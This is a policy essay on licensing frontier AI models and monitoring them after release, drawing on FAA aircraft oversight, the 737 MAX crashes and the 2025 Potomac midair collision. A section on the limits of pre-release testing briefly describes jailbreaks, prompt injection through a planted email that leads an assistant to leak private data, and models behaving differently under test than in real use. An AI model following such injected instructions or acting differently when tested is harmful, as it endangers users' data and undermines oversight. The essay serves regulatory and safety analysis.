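# Monitoring frontier AI models after release under a licensing regime

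## What a license for an AI model is, and why oversight continues after release

A license for an AI model is official permission to release it. The authority that grants the license can attach conditions, and can suspend or revoke it if the developer breaks them. Governments already regulate risky activities such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in roughly this way. Operators get permission first, report to the government while they operate, and follow rules meant to make the activity safer. In December 2026 the United States had no licensing law for AI, though it had an informal practice that critics compared to licensing.

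A model stays in use for months or years after approval, and people learn a great deal about it in that time. Monitoring after release means continuing to collect and analyze evidence on how the model behaves, how people use it and what harm follows. Under a licensing regime, this would be a legal duty. Most of it would fall on the developer, the company that trains the model and would hold the license. Some would fall on deployers, the businesses that build the model into their own products, such as a bank with an AI assistant for its customers.

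### What the license attaches to

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. This benchmark moves as models improve, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and a regulator needs a firmer one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined the category by danger, as highly capable general models that could severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do. As a first filter, they suggested the amount of computation used in training, with 10^26 arithmetic operations as a possible threshold, but they conceded that their definition was too loose to put into a regulation.

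A government can license the company, the model or the use. Europe licenses banks as companies, so a bank needs a license to operate and its supervisor can revoke it. Licensing a model would resemble drug approval, in which each product must pass its own tests before anyone may sell it. A license for a use would cover, for example, a hospital that wants a model to recommend doses. Many existing and proposed AI rules already concentrate on uses, especially in policing and critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach works less well for frontier models because the people most likely to do serious damage with one don't work in a supervised industry. Criminals, for example, will not apply for a license to use a model. Licensing only the company has a different weakness, because a careful company can still release a dangerous model.

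Regulators also have to choose when to require a license. Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) divides the process into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The early stages matter because someone can steal a model before its release. A single license at release can still cover those stages if approval depends on how the developer trained and protected the model. The release license matters most for monitoring because its conditions can last as long as the model is in use.

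Licensing is often confused with three weaker instruments: registration, transparency rules and audits. Registration requires a developer to tell the authority that a model exists and who is responsible for it. Transparency rules require the developer to disclose information such as its safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's practices against a standard. A government can fine a company that breaks any of these rules, but usually only after the model has been released. Under a licensing regime, the developer needs permission before it can release the model. In practice, governments combine these instruments. The US program for dangerous germs and toxins, for example, requires most people who hold them to register, follow handling rules, assess security risks and submit to inspections.

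A government can pull a model off the market without a licensing regime. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed an agency that could demand regular reports from AI companies, write binding rules and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats, but he was undecided on whether it should also issue licenses. A license would give the agency more leverage to obtain information. With emergency powers alone, it has to discover a problem and build a case. If a license includes monitoring conditions, a developer that stops producing evidence breaks the terms on which it may offer the model, even if the agency has not yet found a problem.

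### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

More thorough testing before release would not remove the need for oversight afterward. Testing catches many problems, and nobody in this debate proposes to skip it, but it has limits that more effort only partly removes.

The plainest reason to continue oversight after release is that a general model can do more things than testers can try, and users find uses that testers didn't think of. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the discovery that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Failures can also be discovered late. Years after the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. The same paper cites the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that some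 of a model's abilities are discovered only once a million people are using it.

An AI system can also change after it has been tested. A deployer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own data. It can also connect the model to a search engine, a company's email or a program that runs code. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. Even if the model's own files have not changed, the system built around it can do things that no one tested. This is a problem for a license, which approves a model as it was on a particular day.

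People also try to make the model misbehave. Some look for "jailbreaks", wordings that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the model will read. An email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain instructions for an AI assistant to send out that person's private data. Developers fix these weaknesses and attackers look for new ones, so a safeguard that worked during the test period may fail six months later. Harmful use is also often hard to recognize from the request alone. A marketing department and a propagandist might both ask for persuasive copy, and a tester never sees the circumstances that make the propagandist's request harmful.

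Some harms are too rare to show up in testing before release. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one conversation in a million ends with the model giving real help toward a serious crime. An evaluator who runs 10,000 conversations typical of ordinary use has about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one case. A service that handles 50 million conversations a day would produce about 50 cases daily. Good evaluators improve their odds by searching for specific harms directly, but they can only search for harms they have thought of.

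A model may also behave differently in testing than in real use, which would make the tests less reliable. Anderljung and colleagues described this as a known phenomenon in machine learning and worried most about dangerous behavior that first appears after release.

Releasing a model in stages, to a small group before everyone else, helps with some of this because real users try the model while there are still few enough of them to manage. But the first users are usually partners the developer trusts, who are the least likely to attempt serious harm. Staged release also works only while the developer keeps control of the model. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the files of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

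### From a 2023 paper to Amodei's essay

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which had 24 authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, is a convenient starting point for the modern licensing proposal. It set out three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. It described licensing, the strictest way to enforce compliance, as justified only for the riskiest AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

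They were more definite about what should happen after release. A developer should repeat a light version of its risk assessment regularly, every three months for example, and before any large update. It should also give people a way to report incidents, tighten its safeguards if the assessed risk goes up, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. If tests before release were inconclusive, the paper suggested particularly careful monitoring for a period such as 12 months, after which a model with no clear evidence of severe risk could move to a lower category. Smith, then at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, proposed that the license require developers to monitor the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behavior and report what they found.

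Both works discuss serious objections to licensing. Regulators may lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them, and an agency that depends on the industry for its knowledge can end up serving the industry's interests. Heavy requirements favor companies that can afford them, so licensing might entrench the current leaders. Rules written too early can also target the wrong risks and become hard to change.

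In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei gave that last worry as the reason Anthropic did not ask for binding rules sooner. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and a law written then would probably have missed them. Anthropic instead backed transparency laws and helped to pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's view changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he argued, showed that AI had become a matter of national security.

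The essay proposes a new approach to regulation based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Amodei wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing and audits, as airplanes do, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for those risks, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay.

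The word "reversed" implies that somebody finds out, after release, that a model is no longer safe enough. Of the measures the essay lists, only incident reporting deals directly with that, and it covers harm that someone has already noticed. The list is also closer to a veto than to a license. The power to block a model lets a government stop a release by objecting, whereas a license requires the developer to wait for approval. The comparison with the FAA suggests the stricter reading, a license, but the list is compatible with both.

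These rules would bind the company Amodei runs, and might also benefit it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. It also judged that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That was a fair description of the formal proposals, but within weeks the government was deciding in practice when a frontier model could go on general release.

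### US law in December 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. It also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. But nothing in the relevant section of the final order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

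The president could not have created mandatory licensing through the order alone. A commentary in the legal journal Just Security explained that it would need either an existing statute that authorizes it, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Later events departed from the text. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change of plan "bad news". The company did not want such government vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but it called the limited launch the best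 route to wider access. Reports emerged on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal organization that often criticizes Trump, calls this de facto licensing. It argues that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but that the steps together do, because a request is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, reached a similar verdict in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described an involuntary preapproval regime labeled as voluntary.

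The critics are right that OpenAI waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 and then received it, but the other parts of a license are harder to find. The public has seen no conditions on the release, no standard that the model met and no way for OpenAI to have appealed a refusal. The government also hasn't announced any duty to monitor the model after release. The arrangement controls the release itself but, as far as outsiders can tell, very little after that.

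The framework that the order called for might have filled the gap. A White House official said it was complete by the August 1 deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish it, and most of what is known comes from people briefed on it who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. By their account, during the 30-day review the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Everything they described applies before release.

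Attempts to get the text have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In mid-October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). By early November, the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release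 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In early October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" between the White House and six frontier developers, and Clayton may let the industry form a body to write its own safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force began work in mid-October and has 120 days, which end in February 2027. It has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Unlike the June order, this demands evidence from models in use, but it falls well short of a statutory duty with defined incidents, deadlines and penalties. Congress has bills on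 frontier AI before it, and until one passes, state transparency laws come closest to such a binding duty.

### The work that follows approval

A licensing law would have to turn all this into a six-part routine. For example, deployers might connect a licensed model to their customers' email, where a hostile message could trick it into leaking private data. The authority first sets conditions that specify what the developer must watch for and which changes to the model need fresh approval. The developer then collects evidence of leaks, preferably without reading every customer's email. It measures how often leaks happen and whether the rate is rising, which is difficult when the true rate may be a few cases in a million. It reports to the authority when someone suffers harm or when the rate exceeds an agreed limit. It corrects the problem by changing a filter, cutting the connection to email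 or withdrawing the model. Finally, someone outside the company checks the monitoring, for instance by staging leaks on test accounts and counting how many the developer's system catches.

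## How aviation watches aircraft after certification

The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, has monitored airliners after certification for decades. It approves an aircraft design once, by issuing a type certificate, but the manufacturer has to keep reporting defects for as long as aircraft of that design are flying. Airlines, pilots, mechanics and a separate accident investigator supply further evidence. Flying on a US airline is very safe, partly because of this system. The system has also failed badly at least twice in recent years, and official inquiries have published a great deal about who knew what beforehand.

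### The one-in-a-billion standard

The certification rules for large airliners grade system failures by their consequences. The worst grade, catastrophic, covers failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. The manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which under FAA guidance conventionally means about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. The rules allow a higher probability for failures that would only make the crew's job harder.

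The limit of one failure per billion flight hours came from a rough calculation. Past records suggested that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failing aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They guessed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion hours.

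No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low rate by flying. Five thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. For example, if two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the computers fail independently, with no single software error able to stop both. Many of these calculations also assume that pilots will notice a failure and respond correctly. The FAA checks such assumptions by watching aircraft in service.

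### One defect, from first report to repair

In a hypothetical case, a hydraulic valve that helps move an airliner's rudder can jam without warning. At certification, the manufacturer calculated that this defect would cause less than one crash per billion flight hours. A few years later, a crew feels the rudder stick during an approach but lands safely.

Airlines must send the FAA a service difficulty report, normally within about four days, for listed failures, including fires and flight-control faults, and for anything else they think could endanger a flight. Under the federal rules published on eCFR, the report identifies the part, the time since its last overhaul if known, and the apparent cause, such as wear, a design deficiency or a staff error. Because FAA engineers receive reports from all airlines, they can notice that the same kind of valve has jammed at three airlines in a year,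 even though each airline may have seen it only once.

Section 21.3 of the aviation regulations separately requires the manufacturer to report problems with its product. According to the wording that ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, circulated to its members, the manufacturer must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of 13 listed events. These events include interference with normal control of the aircraft, which covers the sticking rudder. Once a faulty product has left its quality system, the manufacturer must also report any defect that could lead to a listed event, even if none has happened yet.

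The company has 24 hours to report a failure, but according to the text ARSA reproduced, that period begins only when the company has determined that a reportable failure occurred. A manufacturer that takes two months to conclude that its valve is at fault can still meet the deadline. The company also need not report a failure that it blames on improper maintenance or use. Both provisions are reasonable, and they leave a lot to the company's judgment.

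FAA engineers then estimate how dangerous the defect is. The method appears in a draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, and for a fault that is equally likely at any age it is a single multiplication:

expected deaths = failure rate × exposure × chance that the failure causes a crash × deaths per crash

Suppose the valve jams once in 10 million flight hours. If 500 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for their remaining 20 years, they will fly 30 million hours, so the FAA should expect three jams. If one jam in ten causes a crash, that makes 0.3 crashes. If a crash kills 80 percent of the 150 people on board, or 120 people, the expected toll is 36 deaths. The crash rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the rate that certification allows.

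The engineers also calculate the risk to one person on board, regardless of fleet size. For the valve, it is eight in a billion per flight hour. Both figures are useful because a small defect in thousands of aircraft can produce a high expected toll with very little danger to each passenger, while a severe defect in five aircraft may put a few passengers at great risk but barely raise the fleet total. For parts that wear out, the engineers use a statistical curve on which failures become more common with age, because a constant failure rate would be misleading.

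To judge urgency, the engineers forecast deaths over the next 90 days, about 0.4 in this example, which helps managers decide which problems to staff first. They also calculate how many days the fleet can fly before the accumulated risk reaches a guideline, and use that to manage the repair program. A review board considers the results. Draft FAA policy treats the risk estimate as one of several factors in the decision, so a high estimate does not trigger a particular response by itself.

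If the FAA concludes that the valve is unsafe and that other aircraft of the same design probably have the same problem, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order. It normally publishes a proposal first and takes comments. The directive specifies which aircraft it covers, what their operators must do and by when. For example, operators might have to inspect the valve within 500 flight hours and replace it within two years. An operator can ask the FAA to approve another method that gives an acceptable level of safety.

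The FAA cannot inspect every part itself, so it relies on records. For each aircraft, the operator must record which airworthiness directives apply, how and when it complied with each, and when any recurring inspection is next due. Mechanics sign for the work, and FAA inspectors can ask to see the records. When an operator sells an aircraft, the records go to the buyer. Each flight of an aircraft that does not comply with a directive is a separate violation of the law.

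### When the FAA cannot wait

If a defect could cause a crash within days, the FAA can skip the comment period and send operators an emergency directive that takes effect when they receive it. The directive may just give pilots a new instruction, or it may require an inspection before the next flight.

Grounding is the most severe response, and the FAA has done it in several ways. In 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, the agency suspended the model's type certificate. In January 2013, it used an emergency directive to ground Boeing's 787 after battery failures on two aircraft. In January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, it grounded similar aircraft the next day, before anyone had established the cause. Grounding a fleet strands passengers and costs airlines a lot of money, so officials are tempted to try a milder order first, as they did in 2018.

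### Learning about hazards before an accident

Unlike a broken part, a chart misreading that a pilot catches just in time usually leaves no evidence, so it becomes known only if someone volunteers a report.

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential accounts from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA analysts remove identifying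 details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish the reports in a searchable database.

People who file reports with NASA get limited protection from punishment. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

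Airlines run similar programs, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, a committee with members from the FAA, the airline and the pilots' union reviewed each report, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Such a committee can ask the pilot questions and recommend new training, which is harder to do with an anonymous report. If the committee accepts a report, the pilot is generally not punished. This protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Air traffic controllers have a similar program.

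Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, airlines routinely download flight recorder data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as hard landings or dangerously fast approaches, so they can find these events even if no one reports them. The FAA has promised not to use this data to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts. PSA calculated its safety figures per 10,000 flights so that a busy month would not look dangerous just because more aircraft flew.

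One airline may still have too few cases to notice a pattern. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) combines reports and flight data from many companies with other data, such as radar and weather. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, removes the information that identifies participants before analyzing the data, so an airline can contribute without revealing its problems to competitors. The NTSB reported that the program grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. But ASIAS analysts look for patterns and do not evaluate individual events, and PSA said it had to wait three to six months for its data to appear.

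### Why a separate agency investigates accidents

The FAA approves aircraft, writes the operating rules, and runs air traffic control. Any of these may have contributed to a crash, so if the FAA investigated crashes, it would often be investigating itself. Congress gave crash investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which it created in 1967 and separated completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975. Congress reasoned that an investigator has to be free to criticize other agencies and their officials.

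The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It does not set fines or decide who owes compensation, and US law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies and witnesses to cooperate. Cooperation is still uneven. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information during the investigation of the 2025 collision near Washington, sometimes after agreeing to do so. She gave a congressional committee the investigators' full analysis.

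The NTSB is independent, but the FAA can reject its recommendations as long as it responds to them. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that uses a technology called ADS-B to warn pilots of nearby traffic. The FAA replied in November 2024 that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time". The Washington collision happened two months later. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to adopt earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B, as a contributing factor.

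### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

In March 2017, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered the software more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

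*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed public account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and did not hide their anger, but its main numbers come from FAA documents and briefings.

The FAA acted quickly at first. In an emergency directive issued nine days after the crash, it told pilots to use an existing procedure if the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch began to move by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. FAA officials had deleted the name from a draft, and the agency later said that an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure did not look like the problem the procedure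 was written for, so pilots would be slower to recognize it.

In early December, FAA engineers ran the fleet calculation, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. Even with the directive in force, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed the software. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the projection covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, which meant a fatal crash every two years. Good Morning America reported the period as about 45 years. The aircraft stayed in service after a review board in Seattle saw the analysis on December 11.

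Rough arithmetic helps explain the decision. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the aircraft would fly without one for only a small part of those 30 years. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 together had only about a 2 percent chance of a crash in the seven months before the expected fix. But at 3,000 flight hours a year for each aircraft, the implied crash rate was still about 35 times the one-in-a-billion standard, so the FAA was temporarily accepting a risk that it would never have accepted at certification.

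The 2 percent also depended on a guess that 99 percent of crews would recover. By December 2018, MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights, made by the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days. Only one of the two crews recovered. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they give little support to 99 percent. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give more than one expected crash before July.

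Boeing had evidence against the optimistic guess. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation, a delay the pilot judged "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within about four seconds. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had shared the result with the FAA.

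It is also unclear how far up the FAA the analysis went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details. He defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials briefed the committee's leaders and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". By then, the agency's own review of MCAS had found no violation of its certification rules.

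On March 10, 2019, MCAS misfired on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China and the European Union had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

The risk method still had weaknesses after the crisis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in the results. A range would have been more useful to the Seattle board than a single number, because its lower and upper ends would have supported opposite decisions. The National Academies also learned that the agency had only one recognized expert in the method.

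### The records around Washington before January 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that passed close to the approach to one of the airport's runways. The route's altitude limit there was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

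Investigators soon found that the danger had been visible in the data for years. KBIA (2025), a Missouri public radio station, reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters from October 2021 through December 2024, or one event for every 62 operations. According to FlightGlobal, an event counted if the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and many such encounters are routine and legal near a busy airport. In 85 much more alarming events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

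The NTSB formed a group to sort out the records because its first estimates conflicted with later ones, as its chair explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The total of 15,214 events over 39 months matches the final analysis, which gives 390 a month. The averages Price and Homendy presented show how much the apparent size of the problem depends on what one counts.

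| Event near the airport | Average | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | 18 a year | Feb. 2020 to Oct. 2024 |
| Commands to airline pilots from onboard collision-avoidance systems | 15 a month | Apr. 2023 to Mar. 2025 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month | Jan. 2018 to Feb. 2025 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month | Jan. 2018 to Feb. 2025 |
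| Airplane and helicopter within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month | Oct. 2021 to Dec. 2024 |

Before the accident, the FAA could have counted close encounters from its radar data but did not. It also had no agreed definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or track the trend at one of them. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's automated system flagged 874 events around the airport for human review. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule.

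At the NTSB's hearing, the FAA official Nick Fuller said that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", as CBS News reported. But compliance provided very little safety. By the NTSB's calculation, a helicopter that kept to 200 feet above the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct approach path. The system relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliner and stay away from it. That had worked thousands of times, which made the system look safer than it was.

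The pooled data had a gap at low altitudes, where the collision happened. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the airport because collision-avoidance systems on airliners had issued commands to climb or descend there. Those systems stop issuing such commands close to the ground, and at PSA the cutoff was 900 feet, far above the height of the collision. They still give milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them for analysis.

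The organizations involved also held different pieces of the evidence. PSA contributed to ASIAS but could not see the radar-based counts. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, did not analyze its helicopters' flight data for safety, and had no near-miss reports on file for the area. Yet in the data Price presented, 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, though one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

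Some controllers at the airport had understood the danger without these statistics. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of Route 4, and later repeated the proposal. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

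Controllers filed 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023, and they told investigators that they were comfortable using the confidential system. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organization, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would speak to the NTSB only after retiring. Even with legal protection for reports, managers could ignore a report or make life unpleasant for someone who complained in person.

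Too many warnings also caused trouble. The radar display in the tower gave the same alert for every predicted conflict, however serious. Research that Homendy cites estimated that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts were a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. It sounded again shortly before the crash. About six seconds later, the controller, who was handling 12 aircraft, asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

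In March 2025, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, more than a decade after the 2013 near miss. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved.

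## Setting the license conditions: what to watch and which updates need new approval

The FAA had years of radar data from around Washington but no agreed definition of "too close", so it had no official limit on the number of close encounters. An AI licensing authority can avoid that mistake by requiring the developer to settle its definitions before release. The developer would write them into a monitoring plan, the authority would approve the plan, and following it would become a condition of the license.

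A monitoring plan lists hazards, the specific ways the model could hurt people. An analyst can look for "a novice breaks into a company's network with the model's help", but "cyber risk" is too vague to monitor. For each hazard, the plan names an indicator, a quantity that should rise if the problem gets worse, and records its level at release. The plan also sets an action threshold and states who must act when the indicator crosses it, and by what deadline.

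These conditions should be set before release. Once the model is earning money, a company that has to decide under pressure whether 4 percent is too high is likely to find reasons why it isn't. The FAA's December 2018 risk estimate for the 737 MAX came with no required response, and the aircraft kept flying. If the license included an action threshold, a developer could still argue that an alarm was false, but it would have to carry out the agreed response in the meantime.

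The table works through two hazards for an imaginary service with 50 million conversations a day and 100 million weekly users. All its numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Help with cyberattacks | Worsening of mental health crises |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone who could not break into a network alone does so with the model's help | The model strengthens a user's delusions or suicidal intentions |
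| Indicator | Conversations per 10 million in which the model gave working help against a network the user had no apparent right to enter | Share of conversations with a user in crisis in which clinicians judge that the model made things worse |
| Level at release | 2 | 3 percent |
| Action threshold | 4, averaged over a week, or one confirmed break-in at a hospital or utility | 4 percent over a week, or a one-point rise among users who received an update |
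| Who must act | Head of misuse prevention | Head of user safety, advised by a clinician |
| Response and deadline | Close the accounts and tighten the filter within 24 hours. If the rate is still above 4 after a week, limit code-running tools to verified security professionals | Pause or reverse the latest update within 48 hours. Explain the rise to the authority within 14 days |

### Choosing the cyberattack threshold

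The hacking indicator counts only cases in which the help works and the user seems to have no right to be in the network. Counting all requests about hacking would be easy but nearly useless, because security professionals testing their own systems ask for the same attack code as criminals. People have to judge whether a case meets these two conditions, so the plan must also specify how many conversations they will sample.

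The threshold of 4 attacks per 10 million conversations comes from the same kind of multiplication FAA engineers would use for a jamming valve. At the release level, the model helps with about 10 attacks a day, or 3,650 a year. If one in 100 succeeds and the average break-in costs the victim $2 million, the damage is about $73 million a year. If the authority will tolerate $150 million in damage a year, the model can help with about 7,500 attacks a year, or roughly 20 a day, which is 4 in every 10 million conversations.

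The "one in 100" figure is the weak point because it is a guess. If the true figure is one in 20, the damage is already $365 million a year at release, and the authority should not have approved the model with these filters. FAA engineers also had to guess how many crews would recover from an MCAS failure. A plan should state such assumptions next to the threshold and require the developer to recalculate when evidence about real attacks comes in.

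The indicator also doesn't account for growth in usage. If the service triples to 150 million conversations a day and the rate stays at 2 per 10 million, the number of assisted attacks triples but the indicator doesn't change. To keep the damage under $150 million, the authority would have to lower the threshold to about 1.4 per 10 million. The FAA deals with this problem by calculating the risk both to one passenger and to the whole fleet, and an AI plan needs both kinds of figure too.

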